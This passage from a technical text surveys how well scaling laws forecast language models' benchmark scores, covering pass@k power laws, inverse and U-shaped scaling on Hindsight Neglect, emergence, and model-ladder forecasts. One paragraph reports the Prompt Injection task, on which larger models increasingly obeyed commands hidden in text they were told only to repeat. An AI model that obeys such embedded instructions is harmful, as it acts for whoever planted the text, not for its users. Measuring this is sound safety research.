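The formula's steadier constants did not clearly improve its forecasts. Its errors were slightly smaller than the other formulas' for few attempts and slightly larger for many. On MATH the advantage in steadiness disappeared, as the exponent was steady over about two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the formula based on compute. The formula also requires the target model's reference probability as an input. Someone forecasting a model that does not exist yet would first have to predict that probability from compute, which adds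 a source of error.

### How different problems produce a smooth curve

An average over many problems can follow a power law even if no single problem does. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens when a model makes repeated attempts at the same problems.

If a model has a pass rate of p on one problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But when Pythia models attempted 128 MATH problems, −log(average pass@k) fell as a power of k. The table shows how the average can follow a power law when each problem follows an exponential. The last column is for a hypothetical benchmark with pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1).

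| Attempts | Failure rate, problem with p = 0.1 | Failure rate, problem with p = 0.01 | Average failure rate, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.004% | 0.1% |

With many attempts, the average failure rate follows a power law, falling tenfold for every tenfold increase in attempts. A problem with a single-attempt pass rate of p is almost certain to be solved once the number of attempts is well above 1/p. But however many attempts the model makes, some problems are still too hard for that number, and they keep the average failure rate from falling faster. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law at large numbers of attempts if and only if the distribution of single-attempt pass rates follows a matching power law near zero.

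This result concerns the number of attempts, not training compute. For training compute, the paper offers only the hypothesis that loss is the sum of many parts that shrink at different rates, and that a power law emerges once compute is large enough for one part to dominate. If so, that would justify leaving the smallest models out of a fit.

If something similar holds for pass rates, a smooth curve for a coding benchmark doesn't make the pass rate on any single problem predictable. It could rise suddenly on some problems and hardly at all on others. The curve would also depend on the mix of problems, so an exponent fitted to one group might not apply to another, such as the problems the forecaster excluded as too hard. OpenAI's chart covers only 23 problems, so irregularities would average out much less than in a benchmark of several hundred.

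The slope at small scale can also be misleading. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a failure rate can be the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. For example, if the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.2, a power law drawn through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts a rate of 0.11% at 1,000 attempts. The true rate is 0.34%, because the slow term makes up most of it by then. Extrapolating over compute carries the same risk.

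### Apple's 130 training runs

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained their own models at Apple for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They did 130 runs, with up to 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. The main training mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. They tuned the learning rate on a small model and transferred it to the larger ones with a simplified version of µP.

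For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

where accuracy is the score on the whole benchmark. For coding tests, it is the average pass rate for single attempts. Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they average before taking the logarithm, but like OpenAI, they leave out the irreducible term. They assume that a model with unlimited compute could answer everything correctly, though they also give a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mistakes.

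They fitted the formula to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than the largest of these. The table gives the average errors on the three coding and mathematics tests. LBPP is a set of Python problems harder than HumanEval's.

| Test | Error as a percentage of the score | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 5.1% | 1.7 |
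| GSM8K | 9.7% | 5.6 |
| LBPP | 13.4% | 1.5 |

LBPP has the largest relative error mainly because its scores were low, at roughly 11%. The GSM8K forecasts had the largest error in percentage points.

Krajewski and colleagues compared this formula with a more flexible one that allows the slope to change at some level of compute. The average relative error over their twelve benchmarks was similar, 4.7% for the simple formula and 5.0% for the flexible one. The flexible formula did worse on HumanEval (8.3%) and GSM8K (13.9%) but better on LBPP (6.7%).

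The results also depended on the training data. For models trained on C4, a collection of web text, the formula still worked for eight benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

### Direct and two-step forecasts

The Apple formula predicts the score directly from compute, as OpenAI's coding forecast did for the mean log pass rate. Many other researchers use two steps, as Marin did for Delphi's HumanEval projection. Krajewski and colleagues argue that the direct method is better because the second step can amplify any error in the first.

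The two-step forecasts first predicted the loss on correct answers from compute, then converted that loss into a score. Their average error was 6.7% when the conversion used a straight line and 6.4% when it used an S-shaped curve, compared with 2.0% for the direct power law. They were also more sensitive to which runs were included.

This is good evidence, but it is narrower than it first appears. The paper describes the errors as averages over all benchmarks, but the figures for the direct methods match the averages for just five multiple-choice tests. The comparison therefore seems to leave out HumanEval, GSM8K and LBPP, the tests most like the one OpenAI used. The two-step curves also fitted the smaller models slightly worse on average than the direct power law did, so a poor choice of curve may explain some of the difference.

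Hu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their forecasts that used a separate curve for each problem relied partly on predicted loss, and were more accurate than the direct forecasts in three of four cases. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from using predicted loss and how much from treating each problem separately.

The choice between a two-step forecast and a direct fit probably depends on how well the small models already do. Two steps are useful when most small models score close to chance, because their loss still improves. Scores that close to chance give a direct fit little information, and Krajewski and colleagues left out any run that scored less than five percentage points above chance. They also found that direct forecasts can be fragile until the runs in the fit reach a certain level of compute, which varies by task. Once many small models score clearly above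 chance, the extra step may add more error than information.

### Comparison with OpenAI's thousandfold distance

| Forecast | Quantity predicted | Extrapolation distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mean log pass rate on 23 HumanEval problems | About 1,000 | Not published |
| Hu and colleagues | Average pass rate on HumanEval | About 2.5 | 0.05% to 21% of the pass rate |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Logarithm of the average pass rate on GSM8K | About 100 | About 10% of the logarithm |
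| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on HumanEval, GSM8K and LBPP | Up to 6.7 | 5.1%, 9.7% and 13.4% of the score |

Only the distance of 100 is a limit that researchers found by testing longer distances, where the forecasts got worse. The distances of 2.5 and 6.7 reflect the models that were available. Krajewski and colleagues also tried fitting only the runs below a cut-off, which they set as low as 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/600 of the compute of their largest run. The power law's errors stayed fairly low on most benchmarks, but they are averages over all the runs above the cut-off, including many just above it, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were at a distance of 600.

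A forecast is much easier to get right when it extrapolates a short distance. In the worked example for GPT-4's coding forecast, an error of 0.02 in the exponent shifts the predicted pass rate by about 5 percentage points. If the forecast extrapolated to only 6.7 times the compute, the same error would shift it by about 1 point.

The back-test probably failed beyond a hundredfold partly because of the Pythia models. Schaeffer and colleagues used snapshots from the middle of training, before the learning rate had come down, to predict a fully trained model. The ratio of tokens to parameters also varied widely. After the full 300 billion tokens, it was 25 for the largest model and about 21,000 for the smallest, although Schaeffer and colleagues left out the most extreme snapshots. They calculate that straying far from the best ratio can waste most of a model's compute, so models with equal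 compute may have very different pass rates. OpenAI, by contrast, trained its small models specifically to resemble GPT-4.

OpenAI's forecast also started from a higher level of compute. If GPT-4 used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest model in OpenAI's coding fit used about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. The back-test ended near that level, since the Pythia model it tried to predict used 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI's higher starting point could have helped a great deal if forecasts become reliable only above some level of compute, as Krajewski and colleagues found. It also means that none of these studies tested a pass-rate formula over the range of compute that OpenAI's forecast covered.

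The choice of problems may also matter. OpenAI removed the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty, while the Pythia back-test used a random sample of each benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that grouping problems by difficulty could improve forecasts, but leave this to future work. OpenAI's formula also omits the irreducible term in theirs, which is hard to estimate from models much smaller than the target.

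OpenAI's forecast may also have been no more accurate than those Schaeffer and colleagues counted as reliable. A 10% error in the measure would be hard to see on OpenAI's chart.

Researchers can investigate some of these explanations without training new models. Apple has released the losses and benchmark results of all its runs, which come from finished models with known ratios of tokens to parameters. A back-test that predicts only the largest of these models, using fits limited to smaller and smaller ones, would show whether the hundredfold limit is specific to Pythia.

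## Hindsight Neglect, the task on which the trend reversed

OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that was still hard to predict. Larger models did worse on the task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, whereas OpenAI's pass-rate formula assumes that larger models do better.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Hindsight Neglect came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest held in 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, their report on the contest, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) define inverse scaling as performance on a task getting worse as the model's loss improves. They suspected that training on human text rewards some bad habits, such as repeating common errors, and that larger models learn these habits more thoroughly.

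Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions and results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because a task with a faulty answer key would also show inverse scaling.

The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded eleven of them third prizes of $5,000 each, from a pool of $250,000. They gave no first or second prizes because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure it identified would matter in practice.

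### How the task works

An anonymous entrant called "The Floating Droid" submitted Hindsight Neglect, which has 315 questions. Each question describes a bet and its result, and asks whether the player made the right decision. Ten solved examples come first. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the answer given is no. In another, David has a 30% chance of losing $5 and a 70% chance of winning $250. He plays and wins, and the answer is yes.

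The model then has to answer a question like this: David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he plays and wins $5. Did he make the right decision? The expected value of the bet, in dollars, is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70

so the correct answer is no. David was lucky, but the bet was a bad one.

In all ten examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model can match the answers either by calculating the expected value or by checking whether the player won. The final question always has a good bet that loses or a bad bet that wins. A model that always uses the expected value therefore scores 100%, and one that looks only at the result scores 0%. Guessing scores about 50%.

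Some readers of *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the first-round winners, objected that the task is ambiguous because the examples fit both rules. The organisers replied that the people who checked the questions had agreed with every answer. Still, a model trained to continue text has some reason to follow the simpler pattern. The smallest models were only guessing, so the falling scores don't mean larger models had lost an ability. Scores fell below chance at around 10²² FLOP of training compute, when models became good enough to detect the misleading pattern.

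### OpenAI's chart

OpenAI's chart has bars for five models: ada, babbage, curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy falls with each model from ada to GPT-3.5, then rises to 100% for GPT-4. OpenAI didn't print the bars' values; the 100% figure comes from McKenzie and colleagues.

The first three models were smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API, not the small runs it trained to forecast GPT-4's loss and coding performance. McKenzie and colleagues doubted whether GPT-4 belonged to the same series as its predecessors, and they didn't know whether the version in the chart had been post-trained on human feedback. The jump could therefore partly reflect changes other than scale.

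OpenAI published no forecast for Hindsight Neglect, so the chart shows only that extending the downward trend would have given a badly wrong prediction. OpenAI could hardly have registered a forecast before training, because the contest's first round closed on 27 August 2022, about when GPT-4's pre-training ended. But it could have run the task on its small models afterwards and reported the prediction their results implied.

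Those results would probably not have revealed the reversal. The largest model in the coding forecast used an estimated 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, close to where other models' scores dropped below chance. The scores of OpenAI's small models would mostly have been near chance or starting to fall.

### The turn in Google's models

The reversal was already public when OpenAI announced GPT-4. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had reported results on all eleven prize-winning tasks for PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. OpenAI's report cites the paper and describes GPT-4's result as similar.

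The table gives PaLM's accuracy on Hindsight Neglect. In the last column, the prompt also includes an example of step-by-step reasoning, and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering.

| PaLM model | Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 20.0% | 56.5% |
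| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.3% | 97.1% |

With the standard prompt, accuracy falls and then rises as the model grows, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Wei and colleagues found this pattern on six of the eleven tasks. Four others still showed inverse scaling, and PaLM improved steadily on the remaining task.

On four of the six tasks with U-shaped scaling, the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. One was Memo Trap, which asks for a famous quotation with a different ending. As model size increased, PaLM's accuracy on it fell from 54.6% to 31.0%, then recovered only to 40.2%.

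GPT-4's results on other tasks were mixed. It did well on Into the Unknown, which asks which new fact would help answer a question, although PaLM had shown inverse scaling there. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model, so the reversal on Hindsight Neglect was not a reliable guide to other tasks.

### The distractor explanation

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task", which models learn before the real one. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is to notice whether the bet paid off. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task instead of the real one and give wrong answers. Large models ignore the distractor and judge the bet by its expected value.

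This can be written as a simple formula. Suppose a model judges a share h of the bets by their result and a share v by their expected value, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

0.5 + (v − h)/2

A model would score 20%, as the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model did, if it judged 60% of the bets by their result, none by their expected value, and guessed on the rest. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 44.8%, close to the smallest model's 46.7%, but the two may have behaved very differently. The larger model could have judged about half the bets by their result and 40% by their expected value, while the smallest guessed on nearly all of them.

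Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it. *Emergent Inabilities* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) gives it some indirect support by showing that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model got worse at Hindsight Neglect during training, as it would if it gradually learned the distractor. The result doesn't show whether a model then learns the real task.

### Extending a curve past a turn

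If a forecaster had only the two smallest PaLM models, a straight line through their scores with the standard prompt, plotted against the logarithm of compute, would reach −2% at the largest model's compute. The forecaster would round this up to zero, but the largest model scored 88.3%. The first sign of a reversal came from the 62-billion-parameter model, which used about a ninth of the largest model's compute. If the forecast had to span a thousandfold increase in compute, as OpenAI's coding forecast did, only the smallest PaLM model would have been available.

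More questions or repeated training runs would make the curve more precise but wouldn't necessarily improve the forecast. In the formula above, if v is zero for every small model, their scores depend only on h. A curve can then fit those scores perfectly and still give no information about when v will start to rise. The target model's accuracy will be 100% if v reaches 100% and zero if h does, and a more precise curve wouldn't help the forecaster choose between these outcomes.

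*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using a formula that joins several power laws at "breaks", where the slope changes. In a noise-free simulation, the formula could predict what came after a sharp break only if the fit included points very close to the break. The paper concludes that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that is far enough beyond the fitted points.

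Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend this approach to several variables at once, such as model size and the number of training steps. They tested it on a puzzle in which a network must learn to tell whether four hidden positions in a string of 40 bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred steps, yet their formula accurately predicted later results. But they too found that the points used to fit the formula had to be close enough to each break.

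Loss has fallen smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute, and a forecaster can reasonably rely on that record. A new task has no such record, so the forecaster needs some other reason to expect its trend to continue. Even an accurate loss forecast does not rule out a surprise on a particular task, since GPT-4's loss followed its forecast while its Hindsight Neglect score jumped.

Performance can also improve with scale at first and then decline. On Prompt Injection, another of the winning tasks, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying commands hidden in them. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, as they became better at following the hidden commands. This kind of reversal is a greater safety risk than an unexpected improvement, because a forecaster who extended the early trend would have expected larger models to be more secure.

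### Could anyone have seen the turn coming?

One reader of the contest announcement noticed a "kink" in many of the curves and suggested that larger models might reverse the trend. The guess was right for several tasks, but the reader did not predict at what scale the trend would reverse or what the scores would be.

A prompt that elicited step-by-step reasoning would have given a better hint, because with it PaLM's accuracy on Hindsight Neglect never fell as the models got larger. The reasoning seems to have made the difference, since the 8-billion-parameter model scored only 14.0% when Wei and colleagues used the same extra example without the reasoning. But even with reasoning, a forecaster who extended a line through the two smallest models' scores would have predicted an improvement and badly underestimated its size, expecting about 58% from the largest model, which scored 97.1%.

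A finer measure than right-or-wrong scoring probably would not have revealed the turn on Hindsight Neglect. Such scoring can make some gains look abrupt, but here the probability of the correct answer would probably have fallen too, because larger models were becoming more confident in the wrong answer. It might be more useful to test the real task separately, for example by asking whether a bet is wise without revealing its result. If small models were improving at that, a forecaster would have reason to expect a turn. Wei and colleagues caution that the two tasks may interact, so separate tests would be an imperfect guide.

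The best evidence for a finer measure comes from Wu and Lo (2024), *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested 56 models on MMLU and other multiple-choice benchmarks, using a score based on the probability of the correct option. They grouped the questions by how well models did on them before overall accuracy rose sharply. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. These changes roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed flat until both groups improved together.

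Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before performance took off, and averaged the two forecasts. On MMLU this predicted the take-off, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the pattern, and used the full results to locate the take-off. A U-shaped curve would also predict an eventual rise even if the models never improved.

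The sorting may have created part of the pattern as well. The smallest models are close to chance on everything, so the questions with low average scores must be those where somewhat larger models do worse than chance. Grouping these questions together produces a dip in the hard group, even if the dip is partly luck. A similar effect may have contributed to GPT-4's shortfall on the easiest HumanEval problems. A stronger test would be to fix the groups and curves in advance, then forecast performance on a task that no large model had yet attempted.

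More recent studies have found that inverse scaling persists on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, do worse than smaller ones. These make up 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. Small models average 66.1% on them and large models 41.5%, though the gap is large partly because the paper selected problems that showed one.

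*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a smaller model that handles both images and text beat a larger one on part of a benchmark. When both models reasoned step by step, the smaller one kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the result reversed in 101. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. A forecaster who lets models reason to avoid one reversal in a trend may therefore encounter another as the reasoning gets longer.

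## Forecasting multiple-choice scores

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI published no advance forecast of this score or of GPT-4's results on similar tests. Researchers outside OpenAI have tried several ways of forecasting such scores, with errors ranging from under 1 percentage point to more than 10.

### An outsider's forecast of GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-4, an independent forecaster posted a prediction of its MMLU score online. GPT-4 had finished training the previous August, but its scores were still secret.

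The forecaster first estimated GPT-4's training compute, assuming that OpenAI had used 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months. The median estimate was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The forecaster then guessed that GPT-4 had 175 billion parameters, like GPT-3, and 4 trillion training tokens. For those values, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.873 nats.

To turn this loss into a score, the forecaster fitted a straight line relating the MMLU scores of five earlier models to their losses, calculated from the same formula. The last column of the table gives the resulting score.

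| Model | Loss from the formula (nats) | MMLU score | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 | 1.873 (forecast) | 86.4% | 78.9% (forecast) |

The forecast was 7.5 percentage points too low. In a retrospective after GPT-4's release, the forecaster gave the prediction as 79.4% and called its error, 8.1% of the actual score, fairly small. A reader objected that measuring error as a share of the score makes a forecast near the top of the scale look better than it is. GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong, while the forecast implied about 21%, or about 50% more mistakes.

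Much of the error probably came from the assumed compute, which was about a third of the rough estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling both the assumed model size and data brings the compute to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula's loss then falls to 1.838 nats, and the same line gives a score of 86%.

Such a close match would have been partly luck. The line is 9 points too high for GPT-3 and 6 points too low for Gopher, two models with almost the same calculated loss. It also reaches 100% at a loss of about 1.77 nats, above the formula's irreducible loss of 1.69, so it would predict scores above 100% at lower losses. The extrapolation was also short, since PaLM, the largest model on the line, used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

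The retrospective also put GPT-4's loss at about 1.85 nats, close to the forecast of 1.87, but the forecaster had calculated the 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the same five models. Any model that scored 86.4% would have received the same figure, whatever its real loss, so the match isn't a second success. The only loss OpenAI had published was 1.2 bits per word on its own code. The retrospective converted this to 1.73 nats, but the correct figure is 0.83, and a loss on code isn't comparable with the loss in the formula anyway.

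### Abrupt gains

The forecaster could draw a line because four of the five models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Small models usually don't score well above chance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a typical plot of such an ability, scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise quickly. Extending the flat part of the plot would not predict the rise.

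GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing on MMLU, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored at chance. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might be the reason, but PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later scored above chance without the changes they had proposed.

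The largest models in OpenAI's coding forecast used an estimated 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, so nearly all of its small models would have scored at about chance on MMLU. That could explain why OpenAI published no forecast for the test, although it has never given a reason.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergence may be a "mirage" caused by how researchers measure performance. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, accuracy and exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose three models of increasing size get each digit of a five-digit sum right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, with independent errors. They get the whole sum right 3%, 17% and 59% of the time. Accuracy on each digit rises by 20 points with each model, but the score on a test that gives no partial credit rises by 14 points and then by 42.

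Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete. It applies to long answers, but many of their examples, including MMLU, require only a single choice, so there is no chain of digits to get right. They had also checked the loss on six BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. Both sides therefore agreed that flat scores can hide progress. But Wei and colleagues could not tell from the improving loss at what scale the scores would rise, which a forecaster needs to know.

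Some abilities may also have real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, with harder versions needing more. A finer measure wouldn't show a shallow network slowly approaching the solution, because such a network can't reach it. This is good evidence that emergence isn't always an artifact of the measure, but much weaker evidence about MMLU, since nobody has shown that answering exam questions requires a particular number of layers.

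### How wrong answers affect the score

A year after the mirage argument, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which predictability disappears. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They broke the scoring of each question into steps:

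1. Take the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of all the text it could write.
2. Convert the logarithm into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide this by the total probability of the available answers, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

At each step, they calculated how closely the result for each question tracked training compute within a model family. A correlation of 1 means that the result always rises with compute.

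On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step in every model family tested. The second step didn't change the rank correlations, because a higher log probability always means a higher probability. The third step takes the wrong answers into account, which lowered the proportion to about 40%. Marking each question right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

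A model's score on a multiple-choice question can drop even as its probability for the right answer rises. Suppose a question has four options and option A is correct.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 2.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Probability of B | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Probability of C | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Probability of D | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
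| Penalty on A | 5.6 bits | 5.1 bits | 3.1 bits |
| A's share of the four options | 40% | 33% | 60% |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The probabilities are low because the model could continue the question with many other pieces of text. From the small model to the medium one, the probability of the correct answer, A, rises by half. But the probability of B triples, perhaps because the medium model has learned a common misconception, so the medium model gets the question wrong after the small model got it right. A forecaster who tracked only the penalty on A would have predicted steady improvement.

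The Brier score, in the last row, adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the ideal ones, which are 100% for A and zero for the rest. In the example it gets worse along with the accuracy, and in the experiments it restored almost none of the lost correlation. By the mirage argument it should be easier to forecast because it is continuous, but it still depends on the shares the model gives to the wrong answers.

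Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow, because larger models are better at recognising plausible answers. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate thousands of these trends accurately.

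A good forecast for a whole benchmark can still be possible when results on single questions correlate weakly with compute. If every model in a family gets a question right, the result has no correlation with compute but is very easy to forecast. The paper argues that shifts among wrong answers don't cancel out neatly when averaged, but it doesn't forecast any benchmark's score, so it can't show how large the resulting errors would be.

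### Llama 3's two-step forecast

Meta had the same problem when it planned Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024. It used a two-step forecast, as Marin later did for Delphi's MMLU projection.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained small models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, and found the best model size at each level of compute. For the first step, Meta fitted a straight line relating compute to these models' penalty on the correct ARC Challenge answers, adjusted for the answers' length, and extended it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 3,800 times the most compute used for any of the small models, which the paper rounds up to four orders of magnitude.

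For the second step, Meta fitted an S-shaped curve relating the penalty to accuracy. Its small models covered only the lower part of this curve, so it added models from its previous generation, Llama 2. The largest of those used about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*). That is about 1/46 of Llama 3 405B's compute, so the second step extrapolated over a much smaller range of compute than the first.

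Meta described the forecast as "quite accurate", with a slight underestimate of the final score, but gave no figure for the error. It showed a forecast for only one benchmark and published it together with the actual score. The second step had the same weakness as Delphi's, because Meta had trained the Llama 2 models on different data and split their text into different tokens.

Even so, this was a longer extrapolation than OpenAI's coding forecast, and OpenAI had published no forecast for this kind of test. Such extrapolation is easier for a company that already has a fairly strong older model than for one that has only small models. OpenAI had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when it trained GPT-4, so it could have tried something similar for MMLU.

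### Model ladders

The most detailed record of errors comes from Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They used a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the scores of two larger open models, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, on eight benchmarks. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on four different amounts of data.

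The ladder used about 1% as much compute as the two large models together. Its largest run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolated in compute by factors of roughly 80 for the 7B model and 200 for the 13B.

They first predicted the penalty on the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for model size and data. Using both variables instead of compute alone matters because the OLMo models were trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to about 1,400 snapshots of the ladder models taken during training.

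| Benchmark | Error for the 7B model (percentage points) | Error for the 13B model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

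The MMLU result is impressive even though the score rose only modestly, from about 36% for the largest ladder model to about 49% for the 7B model. On ARC Challenge, the score rose from about 40% to 61%, but the forecast gain was only about half that large.

The ARC Challenge forecast went wrong because the ladder overestimated the large models' penalty on the correct answers, by 7% and 9%. On this benchmark's fitted curve, if the true penalty is 0.71 bits per byte, a 10% overestimate lowers the predicted score from 61% to 53%. If the true penalty is 0.30, the same percentage error lowers it only from 94% to 93%. A strong model's score is therefore easier to forecast than a middling model's, which may have helped Meta forecast Llama 3's score.

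Bhagia and colleagues also tested whether a forecast should take account of wrong answers. When they replaced the penalty on the correct answer with a measure that includes the alternatives, the MMLU errors rose to 9.0 and 10.4 points. The new measure varies so little that small errors in predicting it become large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. The measure averages over the questions, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed following each wrong answer separately, but the result still shows that adding information about wrong answers can make a forecast worse.

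Using the loss on ordinary web text, a more general measure, cut the ARC Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points but raised those on MMLU to 1.1 and 2.6. Choosing the best measure for each benchmark after seeing the results would make the forecasts look much more accurate than choosing in advance.

Forecast errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the largest ladder model's results fluctuated more between its last ten snapshots. A forecaster can partly anticipate these errors by measuring the fluctuations before training the large model, and can attach a warning to the less stable benchmarks.

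Forecasts also get worse when the ladder uses less compute. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% of the 7B model's to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. They also used the full ladder to forecast the scores of OLMo 2 32B, which took nearly 600 times the compute of the ladder's largest run. The errors were generally larger, but stayed below 3 points for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

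Bhagia and colleagues tested a one-step formula that predicted accuracy directly from model size and training data. It did far worse than their two-step method, with an average error above 30 points, and had seven constants to estimate from only 16 finished models. Krajewski and colleagues found direct forecasts from compute more accurate than two-step ones, but they used a simpler formula and fitted it to much larger models.

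### The format of the question

The accurate MMLU forecasts were for an unusual version of the test. Bhagia and colleagues compared how probable each answer's text was as a continuation of the question, without showing the model the four options. In the more common version, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, and small models only guess.

Bhagia and colleagues had to use snapshots of the large models themselves to forecast scores on the lettered version. The errors were 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the snapshots came from as late as halfway through the 7B model's training and a quarter of the way through the 13B's. Such forecasts are useful for monitoring a run, but much less so for deciding whether to start one.

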